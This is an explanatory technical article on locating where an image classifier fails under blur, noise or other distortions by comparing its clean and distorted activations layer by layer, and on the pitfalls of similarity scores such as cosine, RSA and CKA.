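# Comparing a neural network's activations layer by layer to find where it fails on distorted inputs

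## What is compared, and what is the comparison meant to show?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are artificial neural networks, which pass the picture through layers of simple calculations. The numerical settings of these calculations, called weights, come from training on a large set of labelled photographs. Such a network can do very well on clean photographs and fail on slightly altered copies. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) describe a network that correctly labelled a photograph "Persian cat", but labelled it "toy poodle" after slight blurring and "chow-chow" after some added noise.

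Researchers compare activations layer by layer to look for where in the network an error on a distorted input starts. They run the clean picture and the distorted copy through the same network, record the numbers each layer produces, and check at what depth the two sets of numbers stop resembling each other. If the numbers are similar in the early layers but differ in the late ones, researchers usually take this to mean that the network still detects the picture's features, such as edges, textures and ears, but combines them wrongly. A distortion here is any change that leaves the correct answer the same, such as blurring the picture, adding noise, redrawing a photograph as a sketch, rearranging its parts, or adding an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change computed to make the network err.

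### From pixels to a class

The smallest part of a network is a unit, which many authors call a neuron. A unit takes in a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\phi$:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \phi(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x} + b)$$

The result is the unit's activation for that input. In the networks that Dodge and Karam tested, $\phi$ is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. A layer's activation vector lists the activations of all its units.

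Most layers of a typical image network are convolutional, because a photograph has too many pixels for every unit to take in all of them. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share a set of weights called a filter. Applying the filter at each position gives a grid of activations called a channel, with high values where the local patch fits the weights.

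VGG-16 is an old design, but its layers form a single chain and researchers have often used it to study distortions. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the network, which takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has thirteen convolutional layers with three-by-three filters, and the number of channels rises from 64 in the first layer to 512 in the last. Max-pooling follows five of these layers, keeping only the largest activation in each two-by-two window and so halving the width and height of the grid. At the last convolutional layer the grid is 14 by 14, so the activation vector has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 entries, compared with about 3.2 million in the first layer. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The last has 1,000 units, one per class,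 and a softmax turns their scores $z$ into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

The region of the input image that can affect a unit is the unit's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its width for a chain of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$ (the number of positions the filter moves at each step):

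$$r_0 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big( (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i \Big) + 1$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. The pooling layers in VGG-16 have stride 2, so a filter of the same size covers more of the image in deeper layers. The receptive field is 3 pixels wide after the first convolutional layer, and 6, 16, 44, 100 and 212 pixels wide after the five pooling layers. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a pixel's influence decays quickly with distance from the centre, roughly as a Gaussian, and that the area that matters in practice is only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

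A late unit can respond to something large because its receptive field is wide. It can respond to a more abstract pattern because each layer builds on the patterns detected by the layers before it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a unit that responds to cars in InceptionV1, another convolutional classifier. Its weights make it respond more strongly when wheel units are active at the bottom of its input region and car-window units are active at the top. The wheel and window units already tolerate some variation in their own patterns, and the car unit inherits that tolerance and adds more.

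Several studies have tried to chart this progression. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected strong activations back into pixels and found corners and colour edges in the second layer of their network, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, trained a VGG-16 to classify scenes and matched each channel against regions that a separate program had marked as objects, parts, materials or colours. Channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 object parts, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. The researchers also showed that the network's decisions depend on these channels. When they set the 20 most important ones for "ski resort"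 to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

Naming features is still partly a matter of judgement. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) warns that interpretation of such pictures is subjective, and *Deep Nets* (2018) calls the evidence "fairly impressionistic". Some units don't fit any single name. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they prefer to define a feature as a direction in a layer, which is a weighted mix of units. Whole activation vectors can be compared without naming any features, but the naming problem returns when someone concludes from the measurement that "the features" have survived.

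### What accuracy leaves open

People can often classify images that a network misclassifies. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) reports that human subjects did better than networks on images with added blur or noise, although the networks matched or beat them on clean images. Many of the misclassified images therefore still contain enough information to classify them, and the network loses that information somewhere between the pixels and the label.

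A network's accuracy on distorted inputs doesn't show where in the network the failure occurs. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Shu (2026) blurred the inputs of a pet classifier and saw accuracy fall from 87.6% to 25.9%. A fall of that size could come from first-layer filters that no longer pick up edges, or from intact features that later layers weight badly. Accuracy also doesn't show how the loss is distributed within a layer. *DeepCorrect* (2017) points out that a few filters might account for most of it, or all of them might contribute about equally.

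A small invented example shows how two different failures can give the same error. Suppose a layer has three units, which respond to pointed ears, whiskers and curly fur. The next layer computes a cat score (ears plus whiskers) and a dog score (ten times curly fur). A clean cat picture gives activations (1, 1, 0), so its cat score is 2 and its dog score is 0.

- In one network, blur changes the activations to (0.1, 0.1, 0.3). The cat score is 0.2, the dog score is 3, and the answer is "dog". The ears and whiskers have almost gone.
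- In another, blur changes them to (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). The cat score is 1.8, the dog score is again 3, and the answer is again "dog". Here the ears and whiskers are nearly intact, and the large weight on a faint trace of curly fur decides the matter.

These mistakes lower accuracy equally, but the activations behind them differ. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it is 1 when they point the same way. Between clean and blurred activations, it is about 0.43 in the first network and 0.97 in the second.

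### The paired procedure

The comparison itself is simple to carry out.

1. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that its weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Collect clean images and make a distorted copy of each, keeping track of which copy belongs to which original.
3. Run both versions through the network and record the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, score how similar the clean and distorted activations are.
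5. Average over many images where the score applies to single pairs, and plot the result against depth. The plot is the similarity curve.

Freezing the network ensures that only the input differs between the two runs. Since both runs use the same network, each entry in a layer's vector, such as entry 17, comes from the same unit both times, and there is no need to work out which units correspond.

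*Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (2019) follows this scheme but measures distance instead of similarity. For each clean and noisy pair, it computes the earth mover's distance separately for every channel in a layer. This distance is roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution of values into the other. The results form a table with a row per image and a column per channel, and the columns with large values mark the channels that noise changes most. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) applies the scheme to frozen networks for medical scans, with matched clean and corrupted images in the same order. It scores their activations with CKA, which compares the geometry of two whole sets of activations.

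A single score per layer averages over features that respond differently to distortion. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) divides the change in each feature by the change in the input image and separates robust features from non-robust ones within the same layer. A middling layer score could therefore mean that all the features have shifted somewhat, or that half are unchanged and the other half are useless.

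The similarity score also can't be used as a measure of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) made the paired comparison in vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. It first used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to convert the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Fine-tuning on corrupted images improved robustness, but the cosine similarities between clean and blurred patches had nearly the same distribution in a network fine-tuned on blurred images as in the original.

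### The inference

The step from a curve to a diagnosis usually goes unstated. Written out, with $k$ for the last layer at which the two runs still agree, it is:

1. Similarity is high up to layer $k$, so the features present there survive the distortion.
2. Similarity falls after layer $k$, so the later layers treat the surviving features differently.
3. The error therefore arises after layer $k$.

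Each of these can fail, and testing them requires experiments beyond the curve. One such experiment is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into the other and observe the output.

The word "differently" in the second premise could be misread, because the weights are frozen and the later layers apply the same arithmetic to both pictures. If the two vectors at layer $k$ were equal, every later activation and the answer would be equal too. Similarity can fall late only because "high similarity" allows a small difference, which the later layers magnify, as the large weight did with the trace of curly fur.

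There is also no fixed border between layers that extract features and layers that combine them. Olah and colleagues describe every unit in InceptionV1 as a weighted sum of units in the previous layer followed by a ReLU, so each layer does both. For example, a wheel unit combines the curves beneath it and supplies a feature to the car unit above it. Suppose that a distorted picture still activates the curve units but no longer activates the wheel unit. The network has detected the features and combined them wrongly if $k$ is set at the curves, but it has lost a feature if $k$ is set at the wheels. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that a network combines features wrongly is not very informative unless the depth is stated.

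### Three idealised curves

The following values are invented. They give the similarity after each of the five pooling steps of VGG-16 for three curves that all end at the same point.

| Curve | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fall | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Late fall | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Steady decline | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

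An early fall suggests that the distortion has damaged the edges and fine textures that later layers depend on. Someone who accepted this explanation would clean up the input or retrain the first layers. Noise plausibly causes an early fall, since Dodge and Karam saw its effect in the first convolutional layer of VGG-16.

If similarity falls only in the late layers, the network fits the description "detects the features but combines them wrongly", and the last layers would be the ones to examine. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports an example in which an expert compared normal images with adversarial ones. The similarity stayed at almost 1.0 through the early layers, then dropped sharply at a layer the paper labels a "diverging point".

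If the decline is steady, no layer stands out. The natural interpretation is that a small initial difference grows a little at each layer, which makes any choice of $k$ arbitrary. Distinguishing a steady decline from a late drop requires measurements at intermediate layers. Dodge and Karam found that blurring a picture changed the first convolutional layer's output slightly and the last one's greatly, but they examined only those two layers, so their results are consistent with either pattern.

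In real networks, the similarity curve can also rise with depth. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five images and measured how far the activations moved from the originals'. Small transformations changed the first layer dramatically and the top layer much less. An early fall in similarity may therefore be harmless if later layers recover, so the whole curve has to be read before blaming the first layers. The curve's shape can also change during training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), the similarity between clean and perturbed inputs declined progressively in the shallow stages as training went on, but fluctuated without a clear trend in the deeper stages.

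## How is the similarity between two sets of activations measured?

The shape of a similarity curve depends on which score is used, and for the same two sets of activations, one common score can be 0 and another 1. Relative distance, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation compare each image's clean activations with those of its distorted copy. RSA and CKA work on whole sets of images, and measure whether the images lie in the same arrangement relative to one another in the clean and distorted conditions.

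Suppose a layer has $p$ units and the researcher has $n$ images. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the layer's activation vector on clean image $i$, and $\mathbf{y}_i$ the one on its distorted copy. Stacking these vectors as rows gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, each with $n$ rows and $p$ columns.

### Scores that follow each image

Relative Euclidean distance is the length of the change divided by the length of the clean vector:

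$$d_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{x}_i\|}{\|\mathbf{x}_i\|}$$

The value of $d_i$ is 0 only if every unit gives the same activation as before, and it has no upper limit. Different kinds of change can give the same value. For example, $d_i$ is 1 both when all activations double and when they all drop to zero.

Cosine similarity compares directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_i) = \frac{\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{\|\mathbf{x}_i\| \, \|\mathbf{y}_i\|}$$

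Cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation vectors, so it stays at 1 if a distortion doubles or halves every activation. The next layer's activations may still change by a different factor, because each unit adds a constant to its weighted sum before the ReLU. For example, a unit with a weighted sum of 1 and a constant of −0.7 has an activation of 0.3 on the clean image. If all its inputs halve, the total is −0.2 and the activation is 0.

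If $r$ is the distorted vector's length divided by the clean one's, the two scores are related by

$$d_i^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_i)$$

If two activation vectors have the same length, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a relative distance of 0.32. A cosine curve can therefore look flat near the top of a plot even when the activations have changed by about a third of their length.

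Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting from each vector its own average over the units, $\bar{x}_i$ or $\bar{y}_i$:

$$\operatorname{corr}(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_i) = \cos(\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{x}_i \mathbf{1},\; \mathbf{y}_i - \bar{y}_i \mathbf{1})$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Pearson correlation ignores overall strength, as cosine does, and also any constant added to every unit alike.

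Each of these scores gives one number per image, which the researcher can examine alongside that image's label and the network's answer. Looking at the spread before averaging is useful because different distributions can have the same mean. A mean cosine of 0.8 could come from 1,000 images that all score 0.8, or from 800 images whose activations are unchanged, each scoring 1, and 200 that score 0.

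### Scores that compare a whole set

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis to compare brain areas, individuals and species, where no one can pair up the neurons. RSA avoids the need for pairing by comparing distances between images. It first makes a table of the distances between every two images in each condition, and then correlates the tables:

$$D^X_{ij} = \|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\|, \qquad \text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\big)$$

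The correlation uses all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Researchers can choose other distances and correlation coefficients, so a paper that reports an RSA score needs to state which distance and coefficient it used.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought a related score, centred kernel alignment, to the study of neural networks. Its linear version starts by centring each column, which means subtracting a unit's mean activation over all the images. With $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ for the centred tables,

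$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|\tilde{Y}^T \tilde{X}\|_F^2}{\|\tilde{X}^T \tilde{X}\|_F \; \|\tilde{Y}^T \tilde{Y}\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every clean unit and every distorted unit. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same number comes from comparing images instead:

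$$\|\tilde{Y}^T \tilde{X}\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^T\tilde{Y}\tilde{Y}^T)$$

Each entry of $\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^T$ is the dot product of two images' centred activation vectors, so the table records which images have similar activations in that layer. CKA is the cosine between the table for the clean images and the table for the distorted ones. Comparing images instead of units also saves memory. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a table with an entry for every pair of units would have about ten billion entries, while a table for 1,000 images has one million.

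RSA and CKA are closely related. The squared distance between the activations $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ for two images equals $\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_j - 2\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j$. Centring the rows and columns of the table of squared distances removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the centred dot products. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between two doubly centred tables of squared distances.

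Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling a whole set of activations changes neither score. CKA also gives little weight to directions in which the images' activations vary little. Suppose a layer's activations vary along two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and a distortion replaces the values along the weaker direction with unrelated ones of the same variance. CKA is then $100^2/(100^2+1^2)$, or 0.9999, so it would not reveal the failure if the class decision depends on the weaker direction.

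A researcher can also study the geometry around a single image, which CKA on a whole dataset can't show. In *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022) changed an image very slightly in many ways and followed the resulting directions through the layers. They estimated how many independent directions remained by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared value. In a ResNet50, a common deep classifier, this number dropped quickly for random noise directions but declined less for small natural changes, such as brightness or rotation, until the final classification layer.

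### A shift and a swap

A constructed example with two units and three images shows how much the scores can differ. The clean activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

- A shift adds (3, 3) to each, giving (4, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 4).
- A swap exchanges the two units, giving (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

The next layer has one unit, with fixed weights, that computes unit 1 minus unit 2. On the clean images its outputs are 1, −1 and 0.

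| | After the shift | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | 4.24, 4.24, 3 | 1.41, 1.41, 0 |
| Cosine | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 1, 1, undefined | −1, −1, undefined |
| RSA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 minus unit 2 | 1, −1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |

RSA is 1 in both columns because the distances between the images remain √2, 1 and 1. CKA is also 1 in both, because centring removes the shift and swapping the units doesn't change any dot product between images. With two units, Pearson correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined, and it is undefined for the third image because both of its activations are equal.

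After the swap, the next layer reverses its answer for two of the three images, even though CKA is 1, its maximum. After the shift, its answers are all correct despite the enormous distances, because its weights cancel anything added equally to both units. Other weights would not cancel the shift. For example, a unit that adds the two activations, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU responds only to the third clean image, but to all three images after the shift.

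The case for ignoring rotations comes from comparisons between different networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that hidden units in two networks have no natural correspondence, so unit 17 in one may compute what unit 305 computes in the other. Kornblith and colleagues describe how such differences can leave a network's function intact. If the next layer computes $\sigma(XW + \beta)$, where $X$ is the activations, $W$ the layer's weights, $\sigma$ its nonlinear function and $\beta$ its constants, then replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$, including a rotation, because the change in the weights undoes the change in the activations.

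A frozen network can't compensate this way, because its next layer applies the old $W$ to the new activations. The layer computes $\sigma(XAW + \beta)$, which is generally a different output. In the swap, $A$ exchanges the columns and $W$ is (1, −1), so the sign of $XW$ flips. Ignoring rotation therefore makes sense when comparing different networks, but within one network it can discard the change that caused the error.

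Kornblith and colleagues argued against using scores that ignore every invertible transformation, even to compare different networks. They proved that any such score gives the same result for all full-rank tables of activations when a layer has at least as many units as there are images. Most convolutional layers would meet that condition when flattened into one long vector. They also tested whether scores could match corresponding layers across ten networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several scores based on canonical correlation. This is strong evidence that CKA can match layers across networks, but the experiment did not compare clean and distorted inputs within one network.

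### Flattening or averaging over positions

The researcher has to turn a convolutional layer's grids of activations into a vector. Flattening the grids keeps every activation as a separate entry. Averaging each channel over its positions gives one entry per channel, which reduces the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 from 100,352 entries to 512.

Suppose one channel responds to ears and has four positions. An ear at the first position gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and moving it two places gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The cosine similarity between the flattened activations is 0, but each set averages 0.25, so comparing averages shows no difference.

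Wald, Ulrich and Köhler (2024), in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks*, object that the usual similarity tables are sensitive to an object's location, which they argue affects neither human perception nor a classifier's decision. They propose a score that treats each image's positions as a set and matches them between the two images before comparing them. This suits questions about what a picture contains better than it suits a middle layer of a frozen network, because the next layer may need the features in a particular arrangement, as the car unit in InceptionV1 does.

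Whether to average activations over positions or flatten them before comparison can reasonably depend on what the network does next. If it averages over positions before classifying, the classifier receives averages. If another convolutional layer follows, flattened activations are closer to that layer's input. Averages can also hide damage from noise, because increases at some positions cancel decreases at others.

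If a distortion moves every image by the same whole number of grid steps, CKA on flattened activations stays close to 1, apart from edge effects, because the columns are reordered in the same way for all images. CKA falls if each image moves by a different amount.

### Raw or centred activations

ReLU activations are never negative, so most units have a positive mean, which affects every cosine. The effect of subtracting the mean depends on which mean is used. In the shift example, the raw cosines are 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Subtracting the clean mean, (2/3, 2/3), from both sets changes them to −0.15, −0.15 and 1. Subtracting each set's own mean removes the shift, so the cosines become 1, 1 and 1. CKA always centres each set on its own mean, so it can't detect that a distortion has shifted every image's activations by the same amount.

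Not subtracting the mean can be just as misleading. For example, a layer might have two units, where unit 1 outputs 10 for every image and only unit 2's output varies. Unit 2 outputs 2, 0, 2 and 0 on four clean images, and 2, 2, 0 and 0 on their distorted copies. The mean raw cosine is 0.99 because unit 1 dominates every vector. CKA is 0 because unit 2's new values are uncorrelated with its old ones.

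A few very large activations can keep cosine similarity high even when most of the others have changed. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) studied image encoders trained to match pictures with captions. In many of the encoders that were robust to changes of dataset, a few units had activations several orders of magnitude above the layer's average. The less robust networks had no such units. Suppose one unit outputs 100 on both the clean and the distorted image, and the squares of 500 other activations add up to 500 on each image. Even if the vector of those 500 activations on the distorted image is at right angles to the one on the clean image, the cosine for the whole layer is 10,000/10,500, or 0.95. Cosine could therefore make an encoder with such units look more stable than one without them.

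Kurtosis is a simple check for outlier units in an activation vector. It is the average fourth power of the vector's entries after rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and Crabbé and colleagues treat much higher values as a sign of outliers. If there are any, the researcher can recompute the cosine similarity without them.

### Too few images

Unlike distance and cosine, CKA overstates similarity when the formula above is applied directly to a small sample. Each table of dot products includes every image's product with itself, and these diagonal entries are positive in both conditions whatever the images show. When there are far more units than images, unrelated vectors are also nearly orthogonal, so the off-diagonal entries are relatively small. Both tables then look much like a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes CKA high.

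For independent Gaussian activations with equal variances, the expected score between two unrelated sets is roughly $p/(p+n)$, where $p$ is the number of activations per image and $n$ is the number of images. With 1,000 images and the layer sizes of VGG-16, that is almost 1 in the first convolutional layer, 0.99 in the last one, 0.80 in a fully connected layer of 4,096 units and 0.50 in the output layer. The estimator's error alone would therefore make similarity appear to fall in the late layers. Real activations are strongly correlated, which makes this effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. Averaging over positions reduces the error. With 512 entries after averaging, the expected score is 0.34 for 1,000 images and 0.05 for 10,000.

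The usual correction sets the diagonals to zero. Let $K$ and $L$ be the tables $XX^T$ and $YY^T$ with zeros on the diagonal. The corrected form of the numerator, known as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), is

$$\text{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)} \left[ \operatorname{tr}(KL) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^T K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^T L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\, \mathbf{1}^T K L \mathbf{1} \right]$$

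and CKA becomes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

It needs at least four images, and it can come out slightly negative when two sets are unrelated.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that this correction creates an error in the other direction if the researcher records only some of the units. Their analysis uses the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy:

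$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the variances along the principal directions. If ten directions carry equal variance and the rest none, $\gamma$ is 10. If $Q$ units are sampled independently from each of two systems with the same $\gamma$, the corrected score averages about $1/(1 + (\gamma-1)/Q)$ times its true value. With 200 units and an effective dimensionality $\gamma$ of 300, two perfectly aligned systems would score 0.40. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that also leaves out the terms that pair a unit with itself.

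This problem is serious for brain recordings because electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons. In a frozen image classifier, a researcher can avoid it by recording every unit, but it returns if they keep only a random subset of units to save memory. The 0.40 doesn't apply directly to that case because the clean and distorted recordings share the same units, which introduces an error into the numerator too.

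Even with both corrections CKA isn't exactly unbiased, because it divides one estimate by the square root of two others. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a distance built from the same ingredients:

$$\text{CKD}^2 = \text{HSIC}(K,K) + \text{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\text{HSIC}(K,L)$$

Their definition also divides each table of dot products by the number of units. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator whose variance is at most proportional to $\text{CKD}^2 \cdot \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is one over the number of images plus one over the number of units sampled from each system. This rate doesn't depend on how complex the space of images is, so photographs don't require an extremely large sample.

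CKD isn't normalised, which is a drawback for similarity curves. A layer with larger activations can show a larger distance for the same relative change, so values at different depths aren't directly comparable. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is generally better than CKA. They recommend estimating its uncertainty by resampling images and units together, but warn that this becomes unreliable when the distance is near zero, where they suggest a permutation test. Distances in early layers under mild distortion may be that small.

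*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared networks on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to see how many images are enough. Linear CKA stabilised at about ten images per class, or 10,000 in all. The researchers used 30,000 for a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with $\exp(-\|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ and uses a small $\sigma$, so that only close neighbours count. Its values still varied slightly more than linear CKA's.

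### A few images can decide the score

More images don't protect CKA from outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations, moved some of the images a distance $c$ in one direction, and compared the result with the original. If a share $\rho$ of the images stays in place, then as $c$ grows without limit,

$$\text{CKA} \to \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{\gamma}$$

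Here the activations are centred, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S$ is the mean activation of the images that stayed in place, and $\gamma$ is again the participation ratio. Because of the centring, moving one image away from all the others has the same effect as moving all the others away from it, so $\rho = 1/n$ for a single outlier. With 10,000 images, $\gamma = 100$ and an outlier of typical original length, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 images haven't moved.

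The researchers then tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 images, then shifted those of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped towards 0, while a single linear classifier still classified both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they were moved very far.

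Researchers also changed CKA scores through training. Starting from a network with 85.9% accuracy, they trained one version to make all its layers similar to each other under CKA and another to make them dissimilar. The two versions had accuracies of 85.5% and 85.4%, respectively. In a network trained to make its layers more similar, the activations for part of one class had moved far away from all the others, although this was not part of the training objective.

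Davari and colleagues made these shifts on purpose, and they accept that many applications may never encounter them. Distorted images could plausibly produce them, though. A corruption that turns a few pictures almost black, or that affects one class far more than the rest, could move a small group of activations a long way. Recomputing CKA without the images whose activations moved furthest would expose this. The small-$\sigma$ version resisted group shifts in an artificial test by Davari and colleagues, but it did worse on the layer-matching task, scoring 80.6%.

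### Choosing a score

| Question | Score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the next layer receive the same input? | Relative distance | Use raw activations, in the form the next layer reads |
| Has the pattern changed, apart from its strength? | Cosine | Check for outlier units |
| Has each image moved relative to the average clean image? | Cosine after subtracting the clean mean from both sets | Don't centre the distorted set on its own mean |
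| Are the images still arranged as before? | Linear CKA with corrected HSIC, or RSA | Use thousands of images and check for outliers among them |
| Do two networks arrange the images alike? | Linear CKA with corrected HSIC, or RSA | Give both networks the same images in the same order |

Relative distance and cosine similarity are the better starting point for finding where a frozen network fails, because they compare activations unit by unit, and the next layer's weights depend on which unit is which. CKA adds information about what a retrained classifier might recover. If CKA is exactly 1, the distorted activations are a rotated, shifted and rescaled copy of the clean ones, so a classifier retrained on them could do as well as before even if the existing layers can't.

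Davari and colleagues advise using several scores, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports both CKA and mean cosine in a study of satellite-image networks. If cosine is low and CKA is close to 1, the researcher can centre each set on its own mean and compute the cosine again. If the cosine recovers, the distortion shifted the activations of all the images together. If it stays low, that suggests a rotation or a swap. If instead CKA is low and cosine is high, a large component common to all the images is probably keeping the cosine up, and the differences between images need a closer look.

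## How much similarity should be expected when no layer is at fault?

A similarity curve needs baselines, which are the scores measured when the network is working correctly or when the inputs are unrelated. Two unrelated photographs might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 at a given layer, so the same score between clean and distorted activations at that layer isn't necessarily high. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't necessarily indicate damage either, because a harmless change to the picture might cause it.

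### Depth alone changes cosine similarity

A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet the cosine between two inputs still changes from layer to layer. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out what happens in one very wide ReLU layer whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. If two inputs have cosine $c$, their activations after the layer have cosine

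$$f(c) = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi}$$

The formula assumes that units have no bias terms. Standard scaling gives the weights a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps the activation vectors at about the same length from layer to layer.

For two orthogonal inputs, $f(0)$ is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. A unit's weighted sums for these inputs are independent, and the ReLU sets each to zero half the time, so about a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. Those units add positive products to the dot product, and no unit adds a negative one. If the sums have variance 1, the average product is $1/(2\pi)$ and the average squared activation is $1/2$, so their ratio is $1/\pi$.

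Applying $f$ repeatedly gives the cosine at each depth. The table lists these cosines for an unrelated pair of inputs and for a pair whose cosine starts at 0.9, as it might for a clean picture and a mildly distorted copy.

| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pair | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Similar pair | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

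After thirteen layers, the number of convolutional layers in VGG-16, the similarities of the two pairs differ by less than 0.06. The network brings all inputs together in the same way, which could look like repair of the distortion to someone who saw only the second row. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) reports that inputs to such networks eventually become perfectly correlated, whatever their starting correlation. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) extends the one-layer result to weights that aren't Gaussian.

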